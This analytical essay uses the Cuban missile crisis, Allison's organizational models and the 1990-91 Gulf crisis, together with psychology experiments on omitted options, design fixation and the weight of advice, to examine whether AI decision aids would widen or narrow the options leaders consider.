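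Khrushchev first offered in private to withdraw his missiles from Cuba if the United States promised not to invade. On October 27, he revived the option of a missile trade with a second, public message that also asked for the removal of the American Jupiter missiles in Turkey. Most of the advisers wanted to answer the first message and ignore the second, arguing that a trade would damage NATO. Kennedy resisted this advice for much of the day because he thought most of the world would find the trade reasonable.

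President Kennedy officially accepted the first offer. Unofficially, he let Khrushchev know that he was ready to negotiate the removal of the Jupiters (Steyer and Laroche, 2013, *Book review*). Robert Kennedy carried that assurance to the Soviet ambassador, and most of ExComm did not know. The president was therefore choosing from a wider set of options than the group that advised him, so a study of the group's discussion alone would miss part of what he decided.

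### Studies of the deliberations

Researchers disagree about how well the group compared its options. The psychologist Irving Janis considered it a successful group that examined the alternatives systematically and stayed open to dissent. Paul Anderson reached a different view in 1983. According to Steyer and Laroche, he worked from detailed notes that participants had taken at four meetings and found that the group made a succession of yes-or-no choices instead of comparing several alternatives side by side, as in the textbook model of a rational decision. Anderson called this decision-making by objection.

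In the meeting recorded in the October 20 minutes, the group compared two plans and listed the advantages and disadvantages of the blockade. It then took up separate questions, such as whether the blockade should cover oil, whether to start before Monday, and whether to call it a "quarantine." Written notes may exaggerate how often the group considered proposals one at a time, because a note-taker is likely to record a proposal and its outcome but leave out half-formed alternatives. Four meetings are also a small sample of a crisis that lasted thirteen days.

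In *Talk at the Brink*, the sociologist David Gibson argues that the advisers mainly told stories about the future, in which one action led to another until the story ended well or badly. He selected about five hours of talk on three decisions from more than 20 hours of recordings of their discussions, made new transcripts, and traced which consequences people mentioned and which they dropped.

The first decision was the blockade. Early on, Kennedy and his advisers believed that bombing missiles that were ready to fire could bring a nuclear attack on American cities. A blockade would give the Soviets time to get the missiles ready, so if it failed, bombing then would be more dangerous than bombing at once. Gibson (2011), in *Avoiding catastrophe*, argues that Kennedy could choose the blockade only because the group gradually stopped discussing this danger. People censored themselves, interrupted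 each other, spoke vaguely or left the danger out, and no one had to plan this. The group went over the same options repeatedly until it could tell a story in which the blockade ended acceptably.

The advisers still discussed the danger to some extent. On October 20 they heard that sixteen missiles were operational, and Rusk asked Taylor whether the United States dared to attack them. Taylor answered that leaving them in place would be riskier. According to the minutes, the discussion then turned to how many more missiles would be ready by December, and nobody worked through what would follow if the blockade failed. This supports a weaker version of Gibson's argument, that the advisers gave the danger little attention.

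The second decision was which ships to stop. Gibson found that the advisers kept giving reasons not to intercept particular ships without working out the consequences of letting them pass. Ships reached the blockade line before the group had settled the matter, so they were let through by default. The third decision concerned Khrushchev's two messages. Kennedy and his advisers had incompatible expectations of how Khrushchev would respond, and they mostly avoided confronting each other about them.

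Gibson's evidence concerns consequences more than options. The advisers had the blockade in mind throughout, but a reason to fear it dropped out of their discussion. This is closer to giving an option the wrong weight than to losing one, and it led to an outcome that most people are glad of. Had the advisers dwelt on the danger, they might have returned to an immediate air strike, so fuller deliberation does not always lead to the safer choice.

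Ole Holsti's *Crisis, Escalation, War* (1972) compared the 1962 crisis with the weeks before the First World War, using the messages and memoranda of European leaders from the summer of 1914. As the 1914 crisis intensified, those leaders wrote more about time pressure and increasingly saw their own alternatives as few and their enemies' as many. Kennedy's group, by contrast, looked for ways to slow events down and to leave Khrushchev a way out. The comparison fits Kennedy's remark about time, but the two crises differed in many other ways, so it can't isolate the effect of time pressure. Leaders in 1914 also had good reasons to write that they had no choice, whatever they had considered in private.

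### Gaps in the record, and the comparison with AI

The tapes are the best record of any crisis of this kind, but they have large gaps. Kennedy chose when to record, and he could not record the advisers' meetings at the State Department on October 17 and 19, where many of them changed their minds. The National Security Council meeting of October 20 survives in minutes. The Joint Chiefs' transcripts of their own discussions were apparently destroyed, leaving notes made in 1976. The recordings are also hard to hear in places, and the John F. Kennedy Library's *Cuban Missile Crisis Meetings* (1962) warns that all transcripts are "imperfect abstracts of spoken conversation." *October 27, 1962 ExComm Transcripts* (Bundy and Blight, 1987) acknowledges that Bundy, who had taken part in that day's arguments, later transcribed the tapes himself.

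Kennedy also knew that he was being recorded. Welch and Blight, in *The Eleventh Hour of the Cuban Missile Crisis*, note that nobody else did, except possibly his brother. This makes the advisers' remarks more trustworthy than the president's, which he could have shaped for historians. But his first-day commitment to bombing does not seem to have been staged, since it reflects less well on him than the decision he eventually made.

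Memoirs are even less reliable. Robert Kennedy's *Thirteen Days* (1969) presents him as an early supporter of the blockade. But on the tape of the first evening, he wondered whether the United States should "get it over with, and take our losses," and whether it could stage an incident like the sinking of the battleship *Maine*, which helped start the war with Spain in 1898. Sorensen edited the book after Robert Kennedy's death and admitted in 1989 that he had removed the explicit promise about the Jupiters. For two decades, the memoir misled readers about which options the president had been willing to use.

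The record is a useful baseline for AI because it shows that experienced people can narrow their options without software. Within one meeting, Kennedy was considering only attacks. A longer list might not have helped, since he had a paper on the blockade in front of him before he discussed that option. An AI aid might have drawn his attention to the blockade sooner or obscured it with more detailed strike plans, but a single crisis cannot show which.

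The tapes do suggest that faster planning could reduce the time leaders have to consider alternatives, an effect that a count of options would miss. On the evening of October 16, McNamara explained that photo interpreters and planners would need until Friday to turn new photographs into target folders for the pilots, so the earliest strike on the missiles would be Saturday, October 20. The blockade gained its support during those four days. Targeting software could now do much of that work in far less time. The delay was partly a choice, since McNamara had said that morning that an air strike was possible within hours if absolutely essential. Kennedy could also have waited even with a finished plan. But he wanted to bomb the missiles on the first day, when the plan was not ready.

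## How organizations shape the list before leaders see it

On the first evening of the Cuban missile crisis, nobody had drawn up plans for the smallest air strike, so Kennedy could discuss it but not order it. Leaders can order a response only after some organization has worked out how to carry it out. Allison (1968) built a theory on this fact in *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*. He argued that most analysts explain a government's actions as if one rational person had chosen them, and he proposed two alternatives. His organizational process model (Model II) explains those actions as the output of large organizations following their routines. His bureaucratic politics model (Model III) explains them as the result of bargaining among officials.

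### The organizational process model

Model II begins with the division of labor. Governments face too many problems for their leaders to handle, so they divide them among departments: diplomacy goes to the State Department, defense to the Pentagon, and intelligence to the CIA. A department that spends years on one kind of problem promotes people who are good at handling it and hears mostly from people who care about it. Its staff then tend to see that kind of problem in whatever comes up.

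Hundreds of people cannot act together by improvising, so each organization relies on standard operating procedures, which are fixed routines for recurring tasks. Allison compares them to a play in American football that eleven players have rehearsed, so the quarterback only has to call it. On average, routines work better than treating every case afresh, but they work worst in unusual cases, and most crises are unusual.

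A complex action such as attacking an airfield requires a cluster of rehearsed routines, which Allison calls a program. An organization's programs for one type of activity make up its repertoire. Repertoires are small, and organizations build them for the situations they expect. In the 1960s, the Air Force's Tactical Air Command designed planes and trained pilots to fight enemy aircraft, although troops in Vietnam were more likely to need air support against enemies on the ground.

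When no program fits, people search for a new answer, but they don't search far. They look first near the symptom and then near the current solution. Plans I to III of October 1962, which differed mainly in how many aircraft would bomb Cuba, look like the results of such a search.

Allison concludes that existing programs make up the entire "range of buttons which leaders can push." Leaders can combine programs and disturb an organization's routines, but they seldom control them. As a result, only actions that the government's organizations have prepared for reach the leaders' list in usable form. Allison treats his claims as tendencies that hold "more or less" from case to case, so a single counterexample doesn't refute them, but they are also hard to test.

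Routines also shape assessments. On September 12, 1962, a CIA agent in Cuba saw the rear of a strategic missile. His report took nine days to reach CIA headquarters, about the usual delay, because faster methods would have endangered agents. On September 19, before the report arrived, the heads of American intelligence concluded that the Soviet Union would not put offensive missiles in Cuba. Allison considers their judgment reasonable given the information they had.

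### Russia's mobilization in 1914

After Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia in July 1914, Tsar Nicholas II of Russia wanted to pressure Austria without provoking Germany. A partial mobilization, calling up only the troops meant for use against Austria, would have suited him. But according to Allison, his menu had "two entrees: full mobilization and no mobilization." The army had no workable plan for anything in between, and the generals feared that a partial mobilization would wreck the railway timetables for a full one. Allison adds that if the Tsar had understood what full mobilization would set in motion, he would have known he was choosing war.

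The Tsar did try the missing option. On July 29 he cancelled a full mobilization and ordered a partial one, but the next day his advisers talked him back into the full one. He had already thought of the middle course and preferred it, so a longer list of ideas would not have helped him. He gave it up because his army was not ready to carry it out, and a finished timetable might have helped.

### The limited air strike of 1962

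Allison's fullest example is the air strike on Cuba. At first, many of Kennedy's advisers wanted a "surgical" strike, a quick attack on the missile sites alone. *The Cuban Missile Crisis, 1962* quotes Sorensen's recollection that this idea appealed "to almost everyone first considering the matter," including Kennedy.

By Allison's account, ExComm asked for a small air strike and left the details to the Air Force, which already had contingency plans for dealing with Castro. The Air Force's planners wanted to guarantee that every missile would be destroyed. They also added storage depots, airports and, for the Navy's sake, the artillery facing the base at Guantánamo Bay. The resulting plan called for as many as 500 sorties, which bewildered the advisers who had requested the strike. On October 21, after provisionally choosing the blockade, Kennedy called in General Walter Sweeney, the head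 of Tactical Air Command, to ask again about a surgical strike. Sweeney would promise no more than 90 percent effectiveness.

Allison argues that this answer was not based on careful study. The Air Force classed the medium-range missiles as "mobile." A mobile missile may be gone by the time the bombers arrive, so the planners assumed they would have to bomb widely and never worked out the limited strike in detail. In the second week of the crisis, civilian experts checked and found that moving and reassembling a missile took six days. Officials reclassified the missiles as "movable," planners specified a limited strike, and it became an available option at the end of that week.

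If Allison is right, planners dropped an option from the list because they misread one label in an assessment. The label accurately described the equipment, since crews could haul the missiles on trailers, but the planners took it to mean that the missiles might be gone when the bombers came. Kennedy saw only the resulting plan for a very large attack with no guarantee of success. Asking for more air strike plans would not have exposed the error, because the planners would have made the same assumption in each one.

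### The record of October 21

Sweeney described his plan in detail that day, including the figures behind the 500 sorties, according to Teaching American History's *Notes on Meeting with President Kennedy During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1962).

| Part of the attack | Sorties |
|---|---|
| Five anti-aircraft missile sites, and cover over three airfields | about 100 |
| 32 to 36 missile launchers, with six aircraft for each | about 250 |
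| Fighters and bombers based in Cuba | about 150 |
| Total | about 500 |

Only half of the sorties targeted the missiles. The others would protect the American pilots or keep aircraft in Cuba from hitting back, and the planners would have wanted them even if the missiles had been immobile. The planners assigned six aircraft to each launcher largely because bombing was inaccurate at the time.

The 90 percent figure was partly a convention. Planners defined success as a 90 percent chance of destroying the targets, because a much higher chance would have required far more aircraft, and then calculated how many they needed. Kennedy heard the figure as a limit when Taylor told him that destroying 90 percent of the known missiles was "the best we can offer you."

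A larger problem was that the 90 percent figure covered only "known" missiles, and changing a label would not have found the others. The Americans had located about 30 of an estimated 48 missiles. Destroying 90 percent of those 30 would have removed a little over half of the missiles in Cuba and left about 20. The remaining threat was smaller than this suggests, because a missile needs a launcher and the Americans had found 36 of roughly 40 launchers.

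A second record of the meeting, McCone's (1962) *Memorandum of conversation among the President, Attorney General, Secretary of Defense*, does mention mobility. McCone wrote that McNamara and Taylor expected any warning to make the Soviets move missiles to unknown locations. Taylor used this to argue for striking the next morning without warning. So in this meeting, the belief that the missiles could move quickly was mainly an argument against a strike that followed a public ultimatum. McCone and Robert Kennedy both opposed the remaining strike option, a surprise attack, which Robert Kennedy compared to Pearl Harbor.

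The president had also lost interest in the small strike. A day earlier he had ordered preparations for an attack on the missiles alone, but in the Office of the Historian's *Notes from transcripts of JCS meetings, October 21*, Taylor tells the Joint Chiefs that the president now wants any strike to "do the whole job." Plan I, a small strike, had reached Kennedy on October 18, so the military had not kept that option off the list entirely, though its details may have been as thin as Allison believed.

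Even the estimate that moving a missile took six days is uncertain. Later estimates suggest that crews could do it in perhaps 48 hours, though the Americans could have tracked such large vehicles. Planners needed about four days to go from new photographs to an attack, which was fast enough if a move took six days but might be too slow if it took two.

By October 25 McNamara was telling Kennedy that a few aircraft had a fair chance of destroying the missiles. A closer look at the word "mobile" contributed to this change, as did low-level photographs, which pilots could take openly once the crisis was public. The evidence supports a weaker claim than Allison's. The label "mobile" made a limited strike look less reliable and a surprise attack look more necessary, but the limited strike also lost support for other reasons.

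### Objections to the model

In *Rethinking Allison's Models*, Bendor and Hammond (1992) criticize the logic of Allison's models without addressing the history. They find it hard to tell what each model assumes, and they argue that many of Allison's hypotheses follow only loosely from his assumptions. They also argue that several key propositions of Model II are logically incorrect. Hoyt (2000) counts their article and one by David Welch, also from 1992, among the high-profile critiques of the approach.

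A small repertoire may not lead to a short list of options, because leaders can combine programs. Ten programs that leaders could switch on and off independently would give 1,024 combinations. Kennedy eventually combined a blockade, a message to Khrushchev, and preparations for an air strike and an invasion. Real programs compete for the same forces, so the true number of combinations is much lower, but it can still be large.

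Bendor and Hammond also ask whether the people in Model II share the same goals. Much of the model concerns officials with limited attention who do what they know how to do. But in *Essence of Decision*, Allison adds that organizations keep lists of options short to control the choice, for example by "serving up one real alternative framed by two extremes." If lists are short because options take a lot of work to prepare, planning tools that reduce that work will lengthen them, but if staffs want to steer the leader, the same tools will help them produce more convincing extremes.

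Allison also underestimated leaders in at least one case. Kennedy ordered the Navy to move the blockade line closer to Cuba to give the Soviets more time to think. Allison inferred from where the Navy boarded its first ship that the warships had not moved as ordered, but had stayed on what he took to be their original line, about 500 miles out. Later evidence shows that the original plan was to stop ships about 800 miles out, and that Kennedy had asked for 500.

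### Options in the Gulf crisis of 1990–91

Leaders' ability to change what organizations do may depend on the stage of the decision. In *Models of Crisis Decision Making and the 1990–91 Gulf War*, Monten and Bennett (2010) study the American response to Iraq's invasion of Kuwait stage by stage. They find that presidents are most powerful in setting the agenda and choosing among options, while bureaucratic politics best explains how officials develop the options.

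At the first meeting of the National Security Council after the invasion of Kuwait, General Norman Schwarzkopf gave President George H. W. Bush two military options: a punitive strike by carrier aircraft, or an existing contingency plan to send 100,000 to 200,000 troops. Dick Cheney, the secretary of defense, thought this range was too narrow and told two military aides to collect more ideas from their own services. General Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, ordered one of them to stop "freelancing." Cheney then reportedly told Powell that there could be no more stalling, but by then Bush was leaning toward the large deployment.

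An assessment ruled out an option again that October, when Schwarzkopf's chief of staff presented a plan to attack straight into the Iraqi forces in Kuwait. Powell and Brent Scowcroft, the national security adviser, asked whether the army could go around them to the west. They were told that initial analysis showed the terrain would not support heavy armor. Scowcroft was "appalled" by the plan, and Cheney had his staff work on an alternative that would put troops in western Iraq. Bush later approved roughly twice as many troops, and the army won the ground war with a massive flanking attack from the west.

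This is a clearer example than the Cuban air strike, because the leaders asked for the missing option by name and eventually got it. But they had months to send plans back. In a two-week crisis, they might have received only the first answer about the terrain.

Monten and Bennett's evidence also complicates their finding about bureaucratic politics. Powell argued for the limited goal of protecting Saudi Arabia, although a general defending a shrinking budget should have wanted a large role in the crisis. Monten and Bennett trace the all-or-nothing options he gave Bush to the army's culture after Vietnam, especially the belief that the United States should fight with overwhelming force or stay out. Shared beliefs about the right way to fight can therefore reduce the options leaders see even when nobody is protecting a budget.

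### Whether AI aids share these limits

*Artificial Intelligence and Foreign Policy Decision-Making* (Berkoff, 1997) concludes that AI would have improved decisions in the Cuban missile crisis and the Yom Kippur War of 1973 and reduced the obstacles to good ones, partly by presenting alternatives and their consequences. Berkoff, an army major writing a master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, considered how decisions by leaders, groups and organizations might have gone with an imaginary AI adviser that could reason and learn. His examples included ExComm's neglect of contingency plans and the Navy's choice of a blockade line.

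This is a thought experiment in which Berkoff decided what the imaginary software could do. One stated aim of the thesis was to persuade officials to pay for such systems. But the thesis also warns that engineers build their own biases into software and that politicians would use AI for political ends. As a remedy, Berkoff proposed spreading AI throughout the government so that no side gained an advantage.

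The case that AI aids could widen leaders' options is strongest where lists are short because planning takes so much work. In 1962, officers needed time to work out each variant of the air strike, and new photographs kept changing the number of aircraft required. Software can draft many variants quickly, and it can search for options very different from the current plan as easily as for similar ones. It can also rerun a plan with "mobile" changed to "takes six days to move," which would show at once how much the plan depended on that label. An AI aid also has no promotion or budget at stake in the options it lists.

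The budgets and beliefs of the people who commission an aid can affect which options it favors. An air force that buys a planning tool will probably have it score plans by the risk to pilots, which would put a strike that leaves the anti-aircraft sites alone near the bottom. If developers train or prompt a model with an army's doctrine and past plans, it may also reproduce parts of the army's culture that no one asked for, such as a preference for overwhelming force. Officials who want to steer a leader can also ask an aid for two unattractive alternatives to the plan they favor, and get them faster than a human staff could write them.

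Labels may be the closest point of resemblance. Assaad and Williams (2026), in *Technology and tactics*, point out that people choose an AI system's data, label it and decide how the system presents its results. They may have to force contestable judgments into discrete categories. The paper describes a hypothetical system for advising leaders on whether to use force. One set of models searches sensor data for signs of escalation, and a second searches intelligence and news reports for anomalies. Together they produce a threat analysis, which goes both to the leader and to a third set of models that suggests strategies. The third set was trained partly on data that people labeled for civilian purposes, presumably in peacetime.

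In such a system, a wrong label in the threat analysis would affect the suggested strategies even if no planner misread it. If a database allows only "fixed" or "mobile," the software that reads it cannot account for the six days a move takes. A language model that processes the original reports might detect the difference and generate a question about it, like those the civilian experts asked in 1962. Assaad and Williams make an engineering argument about an imagined system, so their paper cannot show how often either of these things would happen.

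In 1962, people outside the Air Force reexamined the missiles and reached a different conclusion. If they and the Air Force had relied on the same AI assessment, both might have started from the same label, which is the danger Brittain-Hale and Soldaat see in shared models. Berkoff's remedy might in practice spread one system through the government, which would expose every office to the same mistakes.

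AI would help least with limits outside the planning staff. Given the railway data, a modern scheduling program could probably have produced a timetable overnight for the Tsar's partial mobilization. But the generals would still have had to agree to try it, and officers and railway workers across Russia would have had to carry it out without rehearsal.

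## Why people overlook options that a list leaves out

In 1990 Cheney and Scowcroft noticed that their military options were too few or too crude, and they asked for others. The case against AI decision aids depends on the assumption that this response was unusual and that people seldom add options that a list leaves out. Psychologists have tested parts of that assumption since the 1970s, mostly with students and everyday problems.

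### A list of causes with half its branches missing

*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes the best-known experiment. The researchers showed college students a fault tree, a diagram that traces a failure back to its possible causes, for a car that will not start. The full tree had seven branches: the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition, other engine trouble, mischief, and "all other problems." The students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures each branch caused.

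The researchers showed two smaller groups trees with three of the six branches removed. They warned these groups in the instructions that the remaining branches probably did not cover every possibility. A student who allowed for the missing causes would have added their share to "all other problems."

| What the students saw | Share they gave to "all other problems" | Share that would have allowed for the gap |
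|---|---|---|
| Full tree (93 students) | 7.8% | |
| No starting, ignition or mischief branches (29 students) | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| No battery, fuel or engine branches (26 students) | 22.7% | 61.1% |

Students whose tree left out the starting, ignition and mischief branches moved only about a sixth of those branches' share to "all other problems." They spread the rest over the causes they could see, so their estimate for the battery rose from 26% to 43%. In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also thought the car was less likely to fail at all. If the same happens in a crisis, a short list of ways an enemy could retaliate may make retaliation seem less likely.

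The researchers repeated the test with professional mechanics who averaged about 15 years of experience. The mechanics gave "all other problems" 21.5% when they should have given it 44.1%. Slovic and colleagues judged them almost as insensitive to the omitted causes as the students, but in their data the mechanics did a little better. On the same cut-down tree, they moved about 40% of the omitted causes' share to "all other problems", compared with the students' 16%. Only 29 mechanics took part, but *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* also reports that people who knew more about the subject were less biased, though they still did not fully correct for what was missing.

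Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for why people overlook causes that a list omits. The missing causes may not come to mind. The categories may be ambiguous, so a reader might count a broken starter motor as a battery problem. Or readers may trust the list's author to have included anything important. Trust would be the most worrying explanation for AI aids, because an official system may have more authority than the junior officer who used to write the list.

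The experiment has two limits as evidence about leaders. It concerned the causes of a problem, which are closer to an assessment of the situation than to a list of options. The researchers also asked people how much weight the missing causes deserved, but not to name them. Someone who gave "all other problems" too little weight might still have named the ignition if asked what else could be wrong.

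### How few options people produce on their own

In studies of option generation, people try to name the missing items themselves. In the parking problem, the typical student found only two or three of the 25 good actions. Gettys, Pliske and colleagues (1987) published this line of work in a journal as *An evaluation of human act generation performance*.

The earlier Navy report by Gettys shows which good ideas the students missed. About 63% suggested a high-rise parking structure, which raters put in their top ten and the student newspaper was then giving a lot of publicity. Only 7% suggested the action that raters thought best, improving the campus trolley and transit service, and no more than 10% suggested any one of the other eight.

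Paying students to try harder made little difference. In a follow-up, the researchers paid some students up to a dollar per action, depending on its quality, and others a flat 50 cents per action. The students paid for quantity did somewhat better, but both groups stayed close to the earlier level.

Extra time also helped little in a study by Engelmann and Gettys. Graduate students worked on their department's recruitment problem until they had twice said they were out of ideas, and listed about 30 actions each. They then spent at least a week recording any further ideas in a logbook, and added about two each. Extra days helped Kennedy's advisers more, but they also had new photographs and each other's objections to work with.

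Across the Oklahoma studies, the least productive participant typically listed two or three actions and the most productive more than 30. To find out why the graduate students had done so well, Engelmann and Gettys gave them and a group of undergraduates a problem that neither group had special knowledge of, in which a Canadian student in Oklahoma had run out of money and could not legally work. The 12 graduate students listed 213 actions and the 12 undergraduates listed 127. The graduate students covered an average of 5.0 of the six broad approaches, compared with 3.2 for the undergraduates.

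The graduate students also scored nearly twice as high on a test of divergent thinking, which asked for unusual uses for common objects. Engelmann and Gettys concluded that this ability probably explained the result better than expertise did, although they left the question open. Gettys's other studies support this view, since professional mechanics suggested almost exactly as many explanations for a car fault as non-mechanics did. Experience in government may therefore not be enough to make a leader good at thinking of options that a list leaves out.

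### Effects of a partial list on memory and interpretation

People who think of few options on their own will add few to a list. But the list itself does harm only if people think of fewer of the options it leaves out than they would have without it.

Research on memory gives some reason to expect people to overlook options that a list leaves out. In a typical experiment, people study a list of words and then try to recall it. Those who are given a few of the words as hints tend to recall fewer of the remaining words than those who get no hints, an effect known as part-list cuing impairment. *Deceitful Hints* (Pepe, Moyer and colleagues, 2023) combined 109 samples, totaling 5,605 participants, and found a robust effect of medium size.

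Wallner and Bäuml note in *Part-list cuing with prose material* that researchers have mostly demonstrated this effect with simple word lists and short delays. Hints can also help recall or make no difference, depending on how closely people linked the items when they learned them and how well they can bring the original setting back to mind. The research concerns memory for things people once knew, so it may apply to an adviser who studied the contingency plans last year and is now trying to remember them, but it provides little evidence about inventing a response that nobody has planned.

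Suggestions can also change how people interpret the facts. In one of Gettys's experiments, participants had to guess what an unknown place called area X might be. They learned that most people spent only a short time there, that it had unusual smells and that it opened only during business hours. Participants who first received the suggestion of a bakery tended to add pleasant places such as a flower shop or a restaurant, while those who received the suggestion of a dump tended to add a chemical plant or a sewage works.

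The size of the effect depended on whether people would have reached the suggestion anyway. Suggesting the more popular kind of answer barely changed their lists, but suggesting the rarer kind led them to produce many more answers of that kind and fewer of the popular kind. When the researchers asked participants for an answer that fitted the facts "for another reason," those who could find one showed almost no bias afterwards.

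In a related study, people wrote a story about a young man who inherits a Ford dealership. The researchers told them how the story had to end, for example with the business failing because of his personality. When the participants then wrote other stories about the dealership, they kept returning to the explanation for the first ending. They remembered the facts well on a memory test, so the difficulty was in interpreting those facts in a new way. An assessment that explains the Chinese ship's voyage as weapons smuggling might similarly affect how officers later interpret the tracking data, even if they remember all of it.

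### Fixation on examples, including those from AI

Designers call this problem fixation, which means reusing the features of an example even when they do not suit the task. In *Design Fixation* (1991), Jansson and Smith gave engineering students and professionals problems such as designing a spill-proof coffee cup. Those who first saw a sample design used more of its features than those who did not, including features the instructions had ruled out.

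Generative AI could reduce fixation by offering many alternatives, or increase it by producing variations on what the user already has in mind. Wadinambiarachchi, Kelly and colleagues tested this in *The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking* (2024). They showed 60 people an example and asked them to sketch their own ideas. Some worked with an AI image generator, some with an image search engine and some with neither. Those who used the generator stayed closer to the example than those who worked without help, and their ideas were fewer, less varied and less original. The researchers thought much depended on how people wrote their prompts and used the results. A planner who asks an aid for strike options may become fixated in the same way, because the request already gives strikes as the example.

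That experiment measured variety within each person's work, not across a group. People can each produce a varied list even if all their lists are alike. Suppose five advisers working alone each bring a president four options, with no overlap, so the president hears 20 options. If the advisers instead consult the same AI system, each might bring six options, five that everyone brings and one that nobody else does. Each adviser's list is then longer, but the president hears only 10 options.

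Experiments have found that people who use language models produce less varied ideas as a group. Doshi and Hauser, in *Generative AI Enhances Individual Creativity but Reduces the Collective Diversity of Novel Content* (2024), had people write very short stories, some of them with story ideas from a language model. Readers rated the stories written with AI ideas as more creative and better written, especially when the writers were less creative to begin with. But those stories resembled one another more than the stories people wrote alone. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch found a similar loss of variety in *ChatGPT Decreases Idea Diversity in Brainstorming* (2025). When asked to invent a toy using a brick and a fan, several people working separately with ChatGPT gave their toys the same name.

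In *Homogenization Effects of Large Language Models on Human Creative Ideation* (2024), Anderson, Shah and Kreminski had 36 participants work with ChatGPT and with a deck of cards that prompts creative thinking. Different people's ideas were more alike when they used ChatGPT, but each person's own ideas were about as varied with either tool. Participants also came up with more ideas, in more detail, with ChatGPT. So the evidence of a loss of variety across groups is more consistent than the evidence of a loss within one person's list.

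An experiment from the early 1980s helps explain the difference. Gettys's team had pairs of people work on the parking problem in separate rooms, and a computer passed each person's ideas to the other. The participants believed the ideas came from an experimental AI program designed to help them. The researchers compared each pair's output with the pooled lists of two people who had worked alone. The connected pairs produced 41% more actions, but about two-thirds of the increase consisted of minor elaborations of the partner's ideas. They scored about 7% higher on a measure based on the quality of their best actions, which was not a significant difference.

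Receiving suggestions from a supposed machine therefore added little, but it did not reduce the quality of what the pairs covered. Each person's suggestions came from a different human partner, whereas people who use the same chatbot may all receive similar ones. This similarity may contribute more to the group-level loss than receiving suggestions does. If so, the loss depends heavily on how similar the models' outputs are. Stories and toys are also very different from military planning, and much more capable models have since replaced those used in all these chatbot experiments.

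### Air Force officers with fixed and changing lists

Experiments with fixed lists also leave out the new options that appear during a real crisis, as the blockade did in 1962. Mintz, Geva and colleagues (1997), in *The Effect of Dynamic and Static Choice Sets on Political Decision Making*, tested whether this matters by giving top-ranking US Air Force officers an international crisis to work on. Some officers had a fixed list of options, while others received new options during the decision. A computer program recorded how each officer searched through the information.

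Mintz and colleagues expected the officers to work in two stages, first screening out some options and then picking the best of the rest. They found that the officers mixed different ways of deciding. Using a changing list instead of a fixed one significantly affected both how the officers searched and which option they chose.

So the timing of an AI aid's list can matter as well as its content. Software that delivers a complete list within seconds puts leaders in something like the fixed condition, while a human staff that sends up ideas over several days puts them closer to the changing one. The experiment does not establish which is better, and it did not test whether officers notice gaps, since the researchers supplied all the options in both conditions. It is useful here mainly because it studied senior officers and found that their choices depended on how the options reached them.

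### Whether leaders and their advisers fill the gaps

A leader and their advisers together know more than any one of them, but discussion may waste much of that knowledge. Gettys's team asked people to work out a student's likely major from the classes the student had taken, and estimated how often their guesses included the right answer.

| Who made the list | Chance that it contained the right answer |
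|---|---|
| One person | 33.5% |
| Four people in discussion | 42.7% |
| Lists of four people working alone, pooled | 54.0% |

Discussion produced less than half of the gain that four people's separate knowledge made possible. On the parking problem, pairs who talked face to face did no better than one person alone. A leader who shows an AI-written list to a group of advisers may therefore hear fewer additions than the advisers could make from their combined knowledge.

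Assigning people different roles may not help either. In another of Gettys's studies, participants considered a hypothetical crisis in which guerrillas had seized a French embassy and taken hostages. They played the French government, the guerrillas or the hostages, and listed what the French government might do. Their role had little or no effect on their answers. Gettys acknowledged that a laboratory exercise may have missed something that matters in real life. Real advisers also have different knowledge, such as Thompson's knowledge of Moscow, which participants could not gain just by being assigned a role.

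The historical cases suggest that people look beyond a list when they see a specific fault in what they have been shown, as Scowcroft did when he asked about a western route and Kennedy did when he reworked the blockade. Gettys's model of how people generate options would predict this. In the model, people first search their memory for actions that worked in similar situations. They analyze the problem more deeply only if those actions seem unworkable, asking what separates the present situation from the goal and what could close the gap.

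If the model is right, an AI-written list is most likely to stop leaders from looking for other options when every option on it looks workable and is of a kind they already had in mind. A visible flaw or an unfamiliar kind of option is more likely to make people think further. Software that polishes every draft could therefore unintentionally discourage further thought. The frontal attack plan of 1990 was crude enough to provoke a question, which a better-written version of the same plan might not have done.

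## How anchoring and framing steer a choice among options

A polished plan may keep leaders from looking for alternatives. But even when they can see every alternative, a number or a choice of words can affect which ones they take seriously. Anchoring occurs when the first figure or proposal people see pulls their later judgments toward it. Framing occurs when a different description of the same situation or option changes what people choose. Psychologists have measured both effects many times, but seldom in a way that shows whether people stop considering an option or only like it less.

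### The weight of advice

In the standard experiment on advice, a person estimates a number, such as the distance between two cities, then sees someone else's estimate and may revise the first answer. Researchers divide the distance the person moved by the distance to the advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

Suppose a leader puts the chance that the Chinese ship carries nuclear components at 20%. An AI aid puts it at 60%, and the leader settles on 40%. The leader has moved 20 of the 40 points toward the aid's estimate, so the weight on the advice is 0.5. A weight of 0 means the leader ignored the advice, and 1 means the leader adopted it outright. The weight is undefined when the leader's first estimate already equals the advice, because the denominator is then zero. The formula therefore misses cases in which the advice doesn't change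 the estimate but makes the leader more confident in it.

Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, combined 129 datasets covering 17,296 people. On average, people moved their estimates 32% of the way toward the advice when the adviser's description suggested the advice would be poor, 37% when the description was neutral, and 48% when it suggested expertise. No other factor they examined independently predicted the overall weight people gave advice. Averaging two independent, well-meant estimates usually improves accuracy, so moving about halfway is often sensible. By that standard, people tend to give advice too little weight, perhaps because they know their own reasons better than the adviser's.

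These results suggest that an AI aid with official approval could influence leaders more than an unknown staff officer with the same evidence would. But Bailey and colleagues excluded group decisions, so their averages may not apply to a group like ExComm.

Averages can also hide different behavior, as *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* points out. If half the people in a study ignore the advice and half adopt it fully, the average weight is 0.5 even though nobody compromised. In *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement*, family doctors estimating cancer risk gave an algorithm's advice an average weight of 0.54, one of the highest on record, but ignored it completely in 29% of their responses. A leader makes a given crisis decision only once, so the chance of adopting bad advice outright may matter more than the average.

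### How much AI advice moves people

Older research suggested that people trust machines less than they trust other people. *Quantifying machine influence over human forecasters* describes evidence that people adjust their judgments less toward the same information when it is labelled as statistical rather than human. The family doctors' high average shows that this reluctance is not universal, and newer experiments give mixed results.

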